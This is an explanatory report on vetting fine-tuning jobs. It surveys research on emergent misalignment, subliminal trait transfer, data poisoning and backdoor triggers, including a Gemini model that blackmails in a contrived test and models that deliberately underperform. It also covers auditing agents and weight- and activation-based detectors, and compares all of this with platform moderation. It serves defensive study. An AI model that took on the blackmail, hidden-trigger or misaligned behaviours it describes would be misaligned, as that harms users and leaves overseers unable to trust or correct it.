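The ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in 2023 were openly harmful, but ordinary data can also weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites five studies from 2023 to 2025 that found this with benign samples from standard training sets. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on school maths problems. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both models became substantially less safe, though less so than after training on harmful data. A moderation classifier would not flag a file of these maths problems, because each one is harmless.

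Several explanations treat refusal as a separate mechanism that training can disturb by accident. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that benign fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns a harmful request into a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) supports this with models that take speech as input, which could still detect harmful requests after fine-tuning but refused fewer of them. Other researchers have found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, or a small share of the weights. If so, a training file that changes how every answer begins could weaken refusals whatever its subject.

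A model with weakened refusals gives harmful answers only when someone asks for something harmful. Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model develops after fine-tuning on narrow data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no comment or explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or declared that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

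The control experiments matter most for vetting. Models did not become misaligned in this way when they were trained on secure code, or when they were trained on the same insecure answers but the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. That second file differed from the one that caused misalignment only in the users' requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the training data matters as well as the content. A code scanner that checked only the answers would therefore give the same result for both files, even though only one produces a misaligned model.

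The misaligned models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did comply, but showed no comparable broad misalignment. A provider that tests only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Insecure code is at least recognisably faulty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the top-voted answers caused some.

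### Why the broad behaviour is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change in no other way. But according to Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, it is much easier for the model to learn to give bad answers on every subject, as measured by the efficiency and stability of that solution. Roughly, this is a simpler change than learning to give bad answers on one subject while leaving the rest alone.

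Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training, could avoid this. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice under different schedules. If the narrow solution were within reach, some run should have learned the advice as well as the others with clearly less misalignment elsewhere. None did, and the differences between runs shrank as they tested each model on more samples. They used only one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution may still be reachable by other means.

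Researchers disagree about what the model learns. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour and could be used to predict which models would show it. On this account, the training data strengthen a character the model already learned from human writing, and the model then shows that character on every subject.

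*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the persona account. For 822 prompts from real chatbot users, the researchers measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to that average, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and badness was −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). When the researchers instead prompted a model to play an evil character, distance made no such difference. The same training content also had only about half as much effect, on average, in one format as in another.

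If the distance account holds up, it is the more useful one for a provider. A provider has the model's weights, so it could calculate before training which kinds of question lie nearest to a customer's file. But the distances only show where misbehaviour would appear, not whether the file will cause any. The badness scores also came from another AI model, whose ratings correlated at only about 0.6 with a human annotator's.

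Emergent misalignment may be less robust than the headline rates suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. Differences in answer length explained much of the almost immediate recovery that a small number of good examples seemed to produce in a misaligned model. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred benign samples restore good behaviour, but a provider should test such a repair on its own models before relying on it.

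### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An expert can usually find something wrong with the examples that cause emergent misalignment, but may find nothing wrong with those that cause subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining sequences through OpenAI's service. Both models were GPT-4.1 nano. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable change.

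Misalignment passed between models in the same way. A GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code generated number sequences, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered sequences gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, and a filter discarded 56% of its output, removing wrong answers and anything that hinted at misalignment. The student still gave misaligned answers, including some that recommended murder, about 8% of the time.

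Cloud and colleagues searched the filtered data for hidden references by reading samples, asking a language model to judge them, and showing the data to a model as part of a prompt, but none of these methods reliably found any. They also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. A shared starting point mattered in practice too, since traits did not pass reliably between different models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share one.

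Ordinary prose can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased text faithfully, and training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by 11 to 19 percentage points. The effect was about as large when the text contradicted the preference. Data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to what a model learned, may not help either. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it cannot reliably filter out the effect.

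How often this happens on a commercial service depends partly on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. Another team also saw it with full fine-tuning, but in most of those runs it had faded by the end. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method, so customers can't tell which result applies to them.

Because the teacher and student models must match, providers have a better check than reading the data. Many customers generate their examples with a model, often one from the provider that will do the training. The provider could ask who or what wrote the answers and, if it was a customized model on its own service, test that model directly. An unmodified, well-behaved teacher poses little risk, judging by the controls.

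### Why removing the bad examples often fails

In June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, reported that filtering training data often works surprisingly poorly. The team's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* concerns the company's own training of Gemini, but most customers use the same method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The study followed three traits Gemini had after this training. The model expressed negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong, questioned whether the year was 2026 when summarising documents from that year, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

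The team began with seven possible reasons why a trait might survive filtering. The table sets them against the results.

| Possible reason | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Some examples show the trait too mildly for a filter to notice | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, because traits passed between models with different starting weights |
| Training tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it has read about Gemini | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
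| The model infers what sort of assistant would write all these answers, and that assistant has the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on earlier habits | Not the main cause of date confusion or blackmail; possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause strange behaviour however good the answers are | Not the main cause of date confusion or blackmail; possible for negative emotion |
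| Gemini's initial training fixes the trait, whatever data come later | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

To separate these, the team took Gemini 3 Flash from before supervised fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3, an open model without the three traits. Each run used the same prompts with answers from a different source. The model doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both traits largely disappeared when it was trained on Olmo's original answers, or on answers by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Switching to Olmo's prompts reduced negative emotion, whichever model wrote the answers.

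The team then looked for the prompts responsible. Gemini's answer, Olmo's answer or both mentioned a date in 734 of the 10,000 cases and involved role-play in 540. Using Gemini's answers for the date prompts alone was enough to produce date confusion, and using Olmo's for those prompts alone was enough to remove it. The role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. But when the team dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, almost nothing changed.

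Google DeepMind's explanation is that after examples of a trait are removed, the remaining answers still come from Gemini and are consistent with the trait, so the model acquires it anyway. A replacement answer instead shows the model a different way to behave in the relevant situation. The team could not tell whether the model infers a whole character or generalises from milder examples, and it never identified the exact data responsible. Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. It increased when the team used Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the training mix.

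This was an informal report on one family of models, and the team compared replacing answers with dropping prompts for only two of the three traits. A customer's job also usually starts from a finished model rather than an unfinished one. Still, the report weakens the case for deleting the flagged lines and training on the rest. That compromise would give the customer a model and the provider a clean file, but the behaviour might survive. The evidence better supports asking the customer to replace the flagged answers with ones from another source, though a company whose examples record its own staff's work may not have one.

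### When adding clean data strengthens the effect

Bad examples can also do more harm when they are mixed with good ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on sets of 970 examples. Before training, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The rate rose to 6.7% when every example was poisoned, meaning chosen to induce a bad trait, and to 15.7% when only 20% were poisoned and the rest were clean. The extra misalignment appeared only under particular instructions. Under an ordinary instruction, the model behaved much as it had before training.

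The effect was stronger for a harmless trait, answering in German. A fixed set of 5,000 examples never produced German answers on its own, but their rate rose to 72% under certain conditions after the team added 100,000 clean examples.

This result undermines the many rules based on the share of bad examples in a file. In the misalignment experiment, a rule that rejected files with more than half their examples poisoned would have stopped the file that left the model almost unchanged and accepted the one that did more than twice as much damage. Every file had 970 examples, so the more damaging one also had fewer poisoned examples in total. A limit on the number of flags, such as the one calculated earlier, is still useful against files whose bad examples a classifier can recognise, but a file below the limit is not necessarily safer than one above it.

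The experiments used small models and data the researchers had built for the purpose. Some kinds of clean data had no such effect, and in earlier studies clean data had weakened the poison or made no difference, so the result gives no reason to think that adding good examples is generally dangerous. But it does mean a provider can't clear a suspicious part of a file by testing it separately. A provider that lets customers train the same model in several rounds should also examine the data from all the rounds together.

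Passing a screen is weak evidence that data is safe, even when the screen covers all of the data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which data passed a monitor similar to those the company uses in production and still made a small research model misaligned.

### Coordinated behaviour on platforms

Platforms have faced a version of this problem. In 2017 Facebook told the US Congress that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, had published about 80,000 posts over two years through accounts that posed as Americans. Facebook said most of the agency's advertisements could have stayed up if real people had run them. Reviewing posts one at a time could not have caught the violation, because it was in the operation as a whole.

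From 2018, Facebook removed such networks for what it called coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Investigators looked for accounts that shared technical infrastructure, published the same material at the same time or hid who ran them. Once they had established that the accounts were connected and deceptive, they removed all of them, including those whose posts were harmless.

Fine-tuning providers can also look beyond individual examples. A dataset can be harmful even when each example in it is acceptable, and where the examples came from can reveal more than their wording. A provider can check who wrote the answers or which model generated them, and what else the customer has trained, much as a platform's investigators look at who runs an account.

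The comparison with networks of fake accounts fails when nobody intends any harm. Such a network leaves evidence of deception because people had to create the accounts and disguise them. If a business unintentionally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on maths problems, an investigator would find an honest customer and no harmful examples in the data. Platforms could also study what a network had already published, whereas a provider vetting data before training must predict the result from the data alone.

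### Predicting misalignment from the whole file

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such predictions are possible. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This gave more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular failure, and by more than harmless training would. The forecaster had to answer without seeing the trained model.

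Frontier models did badly when simply asked to forecast whether the failure would appear, with AUROC scores between 0.48 and 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared above one where it did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

A more structured method reached 0.801. An AI agent searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and reports any patterns that could corrupt a model. A language model then uses the report to score how consistently the data push towards the specific failure being predicted, and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how often that failure appeared after other training runs and how prone the target model was to it before fine-tuning.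 The method was tested on new datasets and on target models stronger than any in its own training data.

On a test set where the failure appeared in half the cases, the method was right 69.7% of the time, which is too inaccurate for refusing customers. Suppose 1% of jobs are harmful, and the method catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 30% of acceptable jobs. At 820 jobs a day, it would flag about six harmful jobs and 244 acceptable ones. A flagged job would be only about 2.3 times as likely to be harmful as a job picked at random, whereas five flags from the hypothetical classifier made a file about 200 times as likely to be harmful. But the forecast can pick up harm that the classifier cannot count, so a provider could use it to decide which models to test most thoroughly after training.

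The same signals can help find individual examples to remove. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training set, that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. On multiple-choice questions, removing the examples their method flagged led to the least added misalignment, or tied for the least, in all four models they tested. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage was too small to be clear, and comparisons with deleting the same number of examples at random gave mixed results. The small benefit from deletion is unsurprising given DeepMind's findings.

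The forecasts also rely on multiple-choice answers, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. All the datasets were small, and every question was about a specified failure, so the method might miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Providers already train customers' models and test many of them, so they could reduce some of these limitations by using the results to teach a forecaster which files lead to misbehaviour.

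## What does testing the trained model add?

Testing the finished model shows what fine-tuning did, including effects that nobody could have predicted from the training file. OpenAI and Microsoft both run such a test before a customer can use the model. But these tests cover only the questions somebody thought to ask.

### Tests before deployment

Most of the 13 categories in OpenAI's test are also in its public moderation model, but the test also covers sensitive data and support for ideologies that OpenAI's policies forbid. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many test examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories fell short, so that the customer can add training data to improve them. Customers learn more from this than from the file rejection messages they have quoted, which named no category. OpenAI doesn't disclose the thresholds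 or the number of test examples.

Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and measures how often its answers contain violence, sexual content, self-harm or hate. If the rate is too high in any category, the customer can't deploy the model and gets a message naming the category. Microsoft doesn't charge for training a model it rejects, so it bears that cost itself. It records only whether a model passed, not by how much, so nobody can use the result later to decide which models to watch more closely.

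Testing can show when training on harmless data, such as school maths problems, has weakened a model's refusals, because the model will answer harmful requests that the original refused. The provider doesn't have to work out which examples were responsible, or whether the damage came from an earlier round of training.

The questions do have to suit the failure, and a test for emergent misalignment needs innocent questions as well as harmful requests.

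### Behaviour that appears only under certain conditions

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances, for example, to write insecure code when a prompt contains a particular string of characters. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that no fixed set of tests can reliably find such behaviour, because there are too many possible conditions to try.

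If the condition arises in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, a test with 330 ordinary questions has about a 3% chance of including it. If the condition is a string that only the customer knows, the chance is practically zero, and a longer test would barely raise it.

However, the training file often contains the condition, because the model learned it there. A tester who reads the file first can ask much better questions.

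### An agent that reads the file and questions the model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this job to an AI agent. Their auditing agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could use six tools in any order:

- read the training examples one at a time
- get a summary of the whole file, which a smaller model prepared by searching 100 examples at a time for anything suspicious
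- put the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers
- run HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- run a version of that benchmark adapted to what it had found in the file
- write and run Python code

Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10 and the evidence for it. Scores of 9 and 10 meant severe and systematic safety failures.

The study used 13 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were produced using published attacks that got past OpenAI's defences. The other five were trained on benign data: two public sets of general-purpose examples, material on proteins involved in disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

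OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack files. Two of those files reused examples from HelpSteer, one of the benign public datasets. The tool flagged 10.75% of that dataset, including a passage about what death is. In one of the two files, 1% of the examples belonged to the attack, and the tool flagged none of them. A provider that deleted the flagged lines from that file would have lost about a tenth of the harmless data and kept the entire attack.

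The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, so each row below covers 160 audits of attack models and 100 of benign models. The percentages are the share of attack audits that the agent flagged when the threshold limited false positives to 0%, 1% or 5% of benign audits. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tools | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
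|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questioning the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Reading the data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questioning, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questioning, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
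| Data, questioning, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questioning, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same four and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Testing the trained model worked much better when the agent could use the data to decide what to ask. At a 1% false positive rate, the standard benchmark alone caught 19.4% of the attacks and reading the data alone caught 23.1%. An agent that could also question the models and adapt the benchmark to the data caught 47.7%. With every tool, it caught 56.2% and detected each of the eight attacks in at least some audits. Subliminal learning was the hardest to detect.

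More tools did not always help. At a 1% false positive rate, adding the summary to the adapted benchmark cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2%. The small sample partly explains this, because one false positive among 100 benign audits is already 1%. In the set-up that caught 4.2%, at least one benign audit scored as high as any attack, so any threshold that caught an attack also flagged that audit. At a 5% false positive rate, the difference almost disappears.

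*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, found cases where a tool produced relevant evidence but the agent did not use it.

### Benign models with high scores

Some of the benign models' high scores were justified. The Kashmiri model occasionally complied with harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Training on Alpaca, the other general-purpose dataset, can slightly weaken a model's refusals, and the agent was good at detecting this. The teaching examples could help somebody obtain working exploits. The protein model's high score was less justified, because the agent took its answers for false medical information.

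Egler and colleagues counted all of these as false positives because nobody had intended an attack. A provider whose policy covers the model's behavior regardless of the customer's intent might agree with the agent about some of them. But a skilled auditor can also coax bad answers out of a benign model, so a high score doesn't always mean that fine-tuning did any damage.

Repeating the audit reduced errors considerably. In another set-up, ten agents audited a model separately, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. When it could only read the data and question the models, this group caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same two tools. A single audit of that kind took several minutes and cost about $1, so a group audit would cost at least $11, roughly a tenth of the $120 price of an average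 fine-tuning job.

### What the detection rate means for a provider

Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful, and a provider uses the best single agent at a 1% false positive rate. The agent detects 56.2% of harmful jobs at that rate, so it would find about six of the ten. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable jobs. Only about 5% of the flagged jobs would be harmful, so automatically blocking them all would stop about 18 acceptable jobs for every harmful one.

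The same score is quite useful for deciding which jobs to review. A flagged job is about 53 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. At 820 jobs a day, the agent would flag about nine. Each flag would include the agent's questions and the answers it got, so a reviewer could often check the finding without reading the whole file.

Lowering the threshold to find the remaining four harmful jobs would not be worth the extra review. At a 5% false positive rate, reviewers would have to check about 500 acceptable jobs instead of 100, and they would find, on average, less than half an additional harmful job.

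A good score also provides weak reassurance. The chance that a job is harmful falls from 0.1% before the audit to about 0.04% after the agent passes it, so the provider still has reason to watch how customers use the models that pass.

The false positive rate is uncertain too. One false positive in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, at 95% confidence. At the upper end, the agent would flag about 540 of every 10,000 acceptable jobs. Even that range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five benign models, and real customers' data is far more varied.

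Meta ranks posts for its reviewers by how severe the harm could be, how fast people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break the rules. A fine-tuning provider could similarly combine the agent's score with the kind of harm it found and the number of people who will use the model. A model that might give out dangerous instructions would then be reviewed before one that is merely rude, even if the agent were surer about the rude one.

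### Methods that look inside the model

Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind current models, so a newer model in the same role might do better. Several methods from 2026 instead use the provider's access to the model's weights. Some have better reported figures, but on narrower tests.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several hundred copies of an open-weight model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained one small add-on that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour when asked. The add-on can also make a newly fine-tuned version of the same model report what it has learned. On AuditBench, an investigating agent with this tool identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

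The researchers also tried the add-on on nine models produced by covert attacks on fine-tuning services. It identified the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. This figure isn't comparable to the 56.2%, because an attempt counted as a success if any of five guesses was right, with no penalty for false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues used the add-on to look for models that deliberately underperform, it reported this behaviour in 33% of answers from two models that had it, and falsely reported it in about 16% of answers from models that did not.

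Results also vary widely between models. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tested this approach on eight fine-tuned models, seven of which had a hidden behaviour, and the rate of successful reports ranged from zero to 100%.

Comparing the original and fine-tuned models' internal activity can reveal a change before it shows in the fine-tuned model's answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) measured this difference while both models read a small set of prompts, and filtered out changes that reflected only writing style. In the main experiment, the training data mixed harmful medical advice with benign examples. The method separated contaminated from clean models perfectly, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A method that relied on the models' answers detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%.

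That experiment used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters and one kind of harmful data. Of the four small models Parekh tested, one gave clearly weaker results even at 5% contamination. The false positive rate was below 2.5%, but at 2.5% a provider with 10,000 jobs would flag about 250 acceptable ones. Even if the provider also caught all ten harmful jobs among them, 96% of its flags would be wrong.

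In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared the two models' weights directly. Their best method produces a ranked list of words and word fragments that the change in weights seems to promote. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten included one that named the hidden behaviour. They also found countermeasures that defeated the weight comparison but not two methods based on activity and outputs, and another that did the reverse. These countermeasures require control over the training process or the weights, which a customer who only uploads a file doesn't have. A service such as Tinker, where customers write their own training code, gives them more of that control, so its provider would have more reason to use both types of method.

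The training file remains useful even for methods that do not depend on it. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the answers of the original and fine-tuned models to find tasks on which somebody has planted biased content. It worked on more than 200 models with few false positives, but missed most of the poisoned models when its list of tasks to check did not include the affected one. A provider could draw up that list from the customer's file. Benign fine-tuning also changes a model's answers, so the method sometimes mistook words learned from legitimate training for planted content.

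### Rechecking posts and advertisements after publication

Platforms check content more than once. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, screens videos automatically before recommending them to the public and keeps reassessing them while they circulate. Once a video reaches a certain number of views, a human moderator reviews it before it can reach a large audience. TikTok also screens videos before they appear. According to TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's attorney general, its systems may send videos with many views to moderators for another review.

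This arrangement directs reviewers' time to the posts that could do the most harm. A missed violation that ten people see usually matters less than one that ten million see, and a small share of posts typically gets most of the views. The platform can therefore accept a fairly weak first check on every post, as long as the platform catches the missed violations before many people see them.

Advertising is a closer parallel to fine-tuning, since advertisers pay and need approval before they can start. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* acknowledges that its review may miss violations, so Meta can review approved advertisements again and reject them at any time. Meta also monitors how advertisers behave. Under Google's *List of ad policies*, a new review can begin when the company's systems flag an approved advertisement, the page it links to or the advertiser's account.

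Google says in its *Ads Safety Report* that it blocked over 99% of violating advertisements before they ran. That figure can include only the violations Google eventually found, and later reviews are one way to find those it missed.

Google stops showing an advertisement during a new review, and the advertiser cannot appeal until Google decides. Suspending a fine-tuned model during a review could shut down the customer's product. Unless the suspected harm is severe, a provider could instead keep the model running with stricter filters on its answers during the review.

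### Monitoring a deployed model

A fine-tuned model's audience can grow like a video's. A business might try its model with a few employees for a month and then release it to a million customers. The provider could repeat the audit when usage passes certain levels, and improve it with questions people have asked the model.

Monitoring also helps with behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, such as when a prompt contains a secret string. Testers can't guess the string in advance, but a customer who wants the hidden behaviour has to send the string to the model. The provider then has both the prompt and the answer, although it still has to recognise the answer as harmful.

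Microsoft already monitors how customers use their models, whether fine-tuned or not. It filters prompts and answers in real time and looks for patterns of abuse over longer periods. Microsoft says it scores abuse by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional, for instance when a customer repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards. An AI model first reviews a sample of the flagged material, and staff may review it if the model's confidence is too low. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access.

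Some customers with highly confidential data can get an exemption from human review, but Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. These customers are therefore harder to monitor, so a provider that grants such an exemption should rely more on testing the model beforehand.

Monitoring models in proportion to their use has a serious flaw, because a malicious customer may be a model's only user and need only a few answers. A video with few viewers, by contrast, can do little harm. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to one request in 10,000, and the provider examines a random 1% of each model's answers. The provider will see about one harmful answer a day from a model that gets a million requests a day, but only about one every 27 years from a model that gets 100 requests a day.

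The provider should therefore check a larger share of the answers from little-used models. Checking all 100 of the small customer's daily answers takes a hundredth as much work as checking 1% of the large customer's, and would turn up a harmful answer about every 100 days. A single severely harmful answer should prompt a review, however little the customer uses the model. The provider cannot check answers once a customer downloads the weights, as Tinker allows for some models, so the test before release is then the provider's last chance to find a problem.

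## When should a person look at a customer's data?

Classifiers, auditing agents and usage monitoring produce flags, and a provider has to decide which flags a person should check. Platforms make this decision on a far larger scale and can give most posts only a few minutes of review. A fine-tuning provider probably has few enough flagged jobs to spend hours on each, but its reviewers would read files that the customer may have promised to keep secret.

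### How platforms run a review queue

Posts reach Meta's reviewers through user reports and classifier scores. Software handles identical reports together so reviewers don't decide the same case repeatedly, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020).

Reviewers once spent most of their time on users' reports, many of them about mild or acceptable posts. Meta now uses software to settle the reports it can analyse automatically, and ranks the remaining cases by severity, speed of sharing and likelihood of violation. It doesn't publish its formula, but a simple one would multiply the probability of a violation by the harm per view and the expected number of views. Suppose one post has a 90% chance of being a mild insult, which does 1 unit of harm per view, and another has a 30% chance of being a credible threat, which does 100. If each will get 1,000 more views, the expected harm is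 900 units for the insult and 30,000 for the threat. The reviewer should see the threat first, even though it is less likely to be a violation.

Software then routes each case to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains. Their screens have a standard layout, with a tool that highlights slurs and dangerous organisations relevant to the region. Specialist teams take the harder cases. Some of Meta's rules are for these teams alone, because applying them requires information the post doesn't contain, such as whether a veiled threat refers to a real event. Most flagged training jobs probably require outside information too, since a file of examples doesn't show who will use the model or why.

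Ordinary moderation decisions have to be quick. Facebook's reviewers handled about 3 million items a day, according to a 2020 report from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. VentureBeat reported that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers at around that time. Each reviewer would therefore have handled about 200 items a day, which allows 2.4 minutes per item in an eight-hour shift. Breaks and days off would reduce the time per item further.

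### How often reviewers are wrong

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. A second reviewer doesn't always catch the mistake. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta, examined a post that two reviewers had wrongly removed, even though the rules on dangerous organisations allowed reporting on them. Meta couldn't explain the mistake, and said that reviewers don't have to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation.

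Reviewers are particularly likely to disagree about intent. In Zhang, Peng and Loftin's study of written moderation criteria, pairs of annotators agreed about it only 71% of the time. Meta told the board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, and that under its policy on dangerous organisations it removes posts whose intent is unclear. This makes decisions more consistent when thousands of people have minutes for each one, but a provider that can spend two hours on a case doesn't need such a blunt rule.

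Meta's measurements shifted again in late 2025, when the apparent prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to new training and workflows for reviewers.

Figures by language are scarcer. The consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's conduct during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021 and found that Meta had over-enforced its rules on Arabic posts more than on Hebrew ones. Posts in Palestinian Arabic may have gone to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. A provider with two or three reviewers would have this problem with most languages and would need outside specialists or translation.

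### What the work does to reviewers

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. In 2024 Spence and colleagues published a survey of 213 moderators, over a quarter of whom had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing material more often reported more distress, though the link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues. A one-time survey can't prove that the material caused the distress. It also leaves out moderators who had already quit because of their distress, so it may understate the harm.

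A provider's reviewers would see far fewer items than platform moderators do, but a larger share may be distressing. A crisis line's training file might hold thousands of conversations about suicide, and a reviewer on a team of one or two has hardly anyone to share the reading with. The reviewer should be able to start from a summary and read only as many examples as the decision requires.

### AI takes over the first review

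In its third-quarter 2025 report, Meta said language models would take over more of its review work. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside vendors, which have included Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026). Meta was aiming for more than 90% in certain formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). In August 2025, TikTok also put several hundred trust and safety jobs in Britain at risk, and said automation already accounted for over 85% of its removals.

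People at Meta still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and decide on reports to law enforcement. Meta says it compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and lets the system take over only once it consistently does better than the existing methods.

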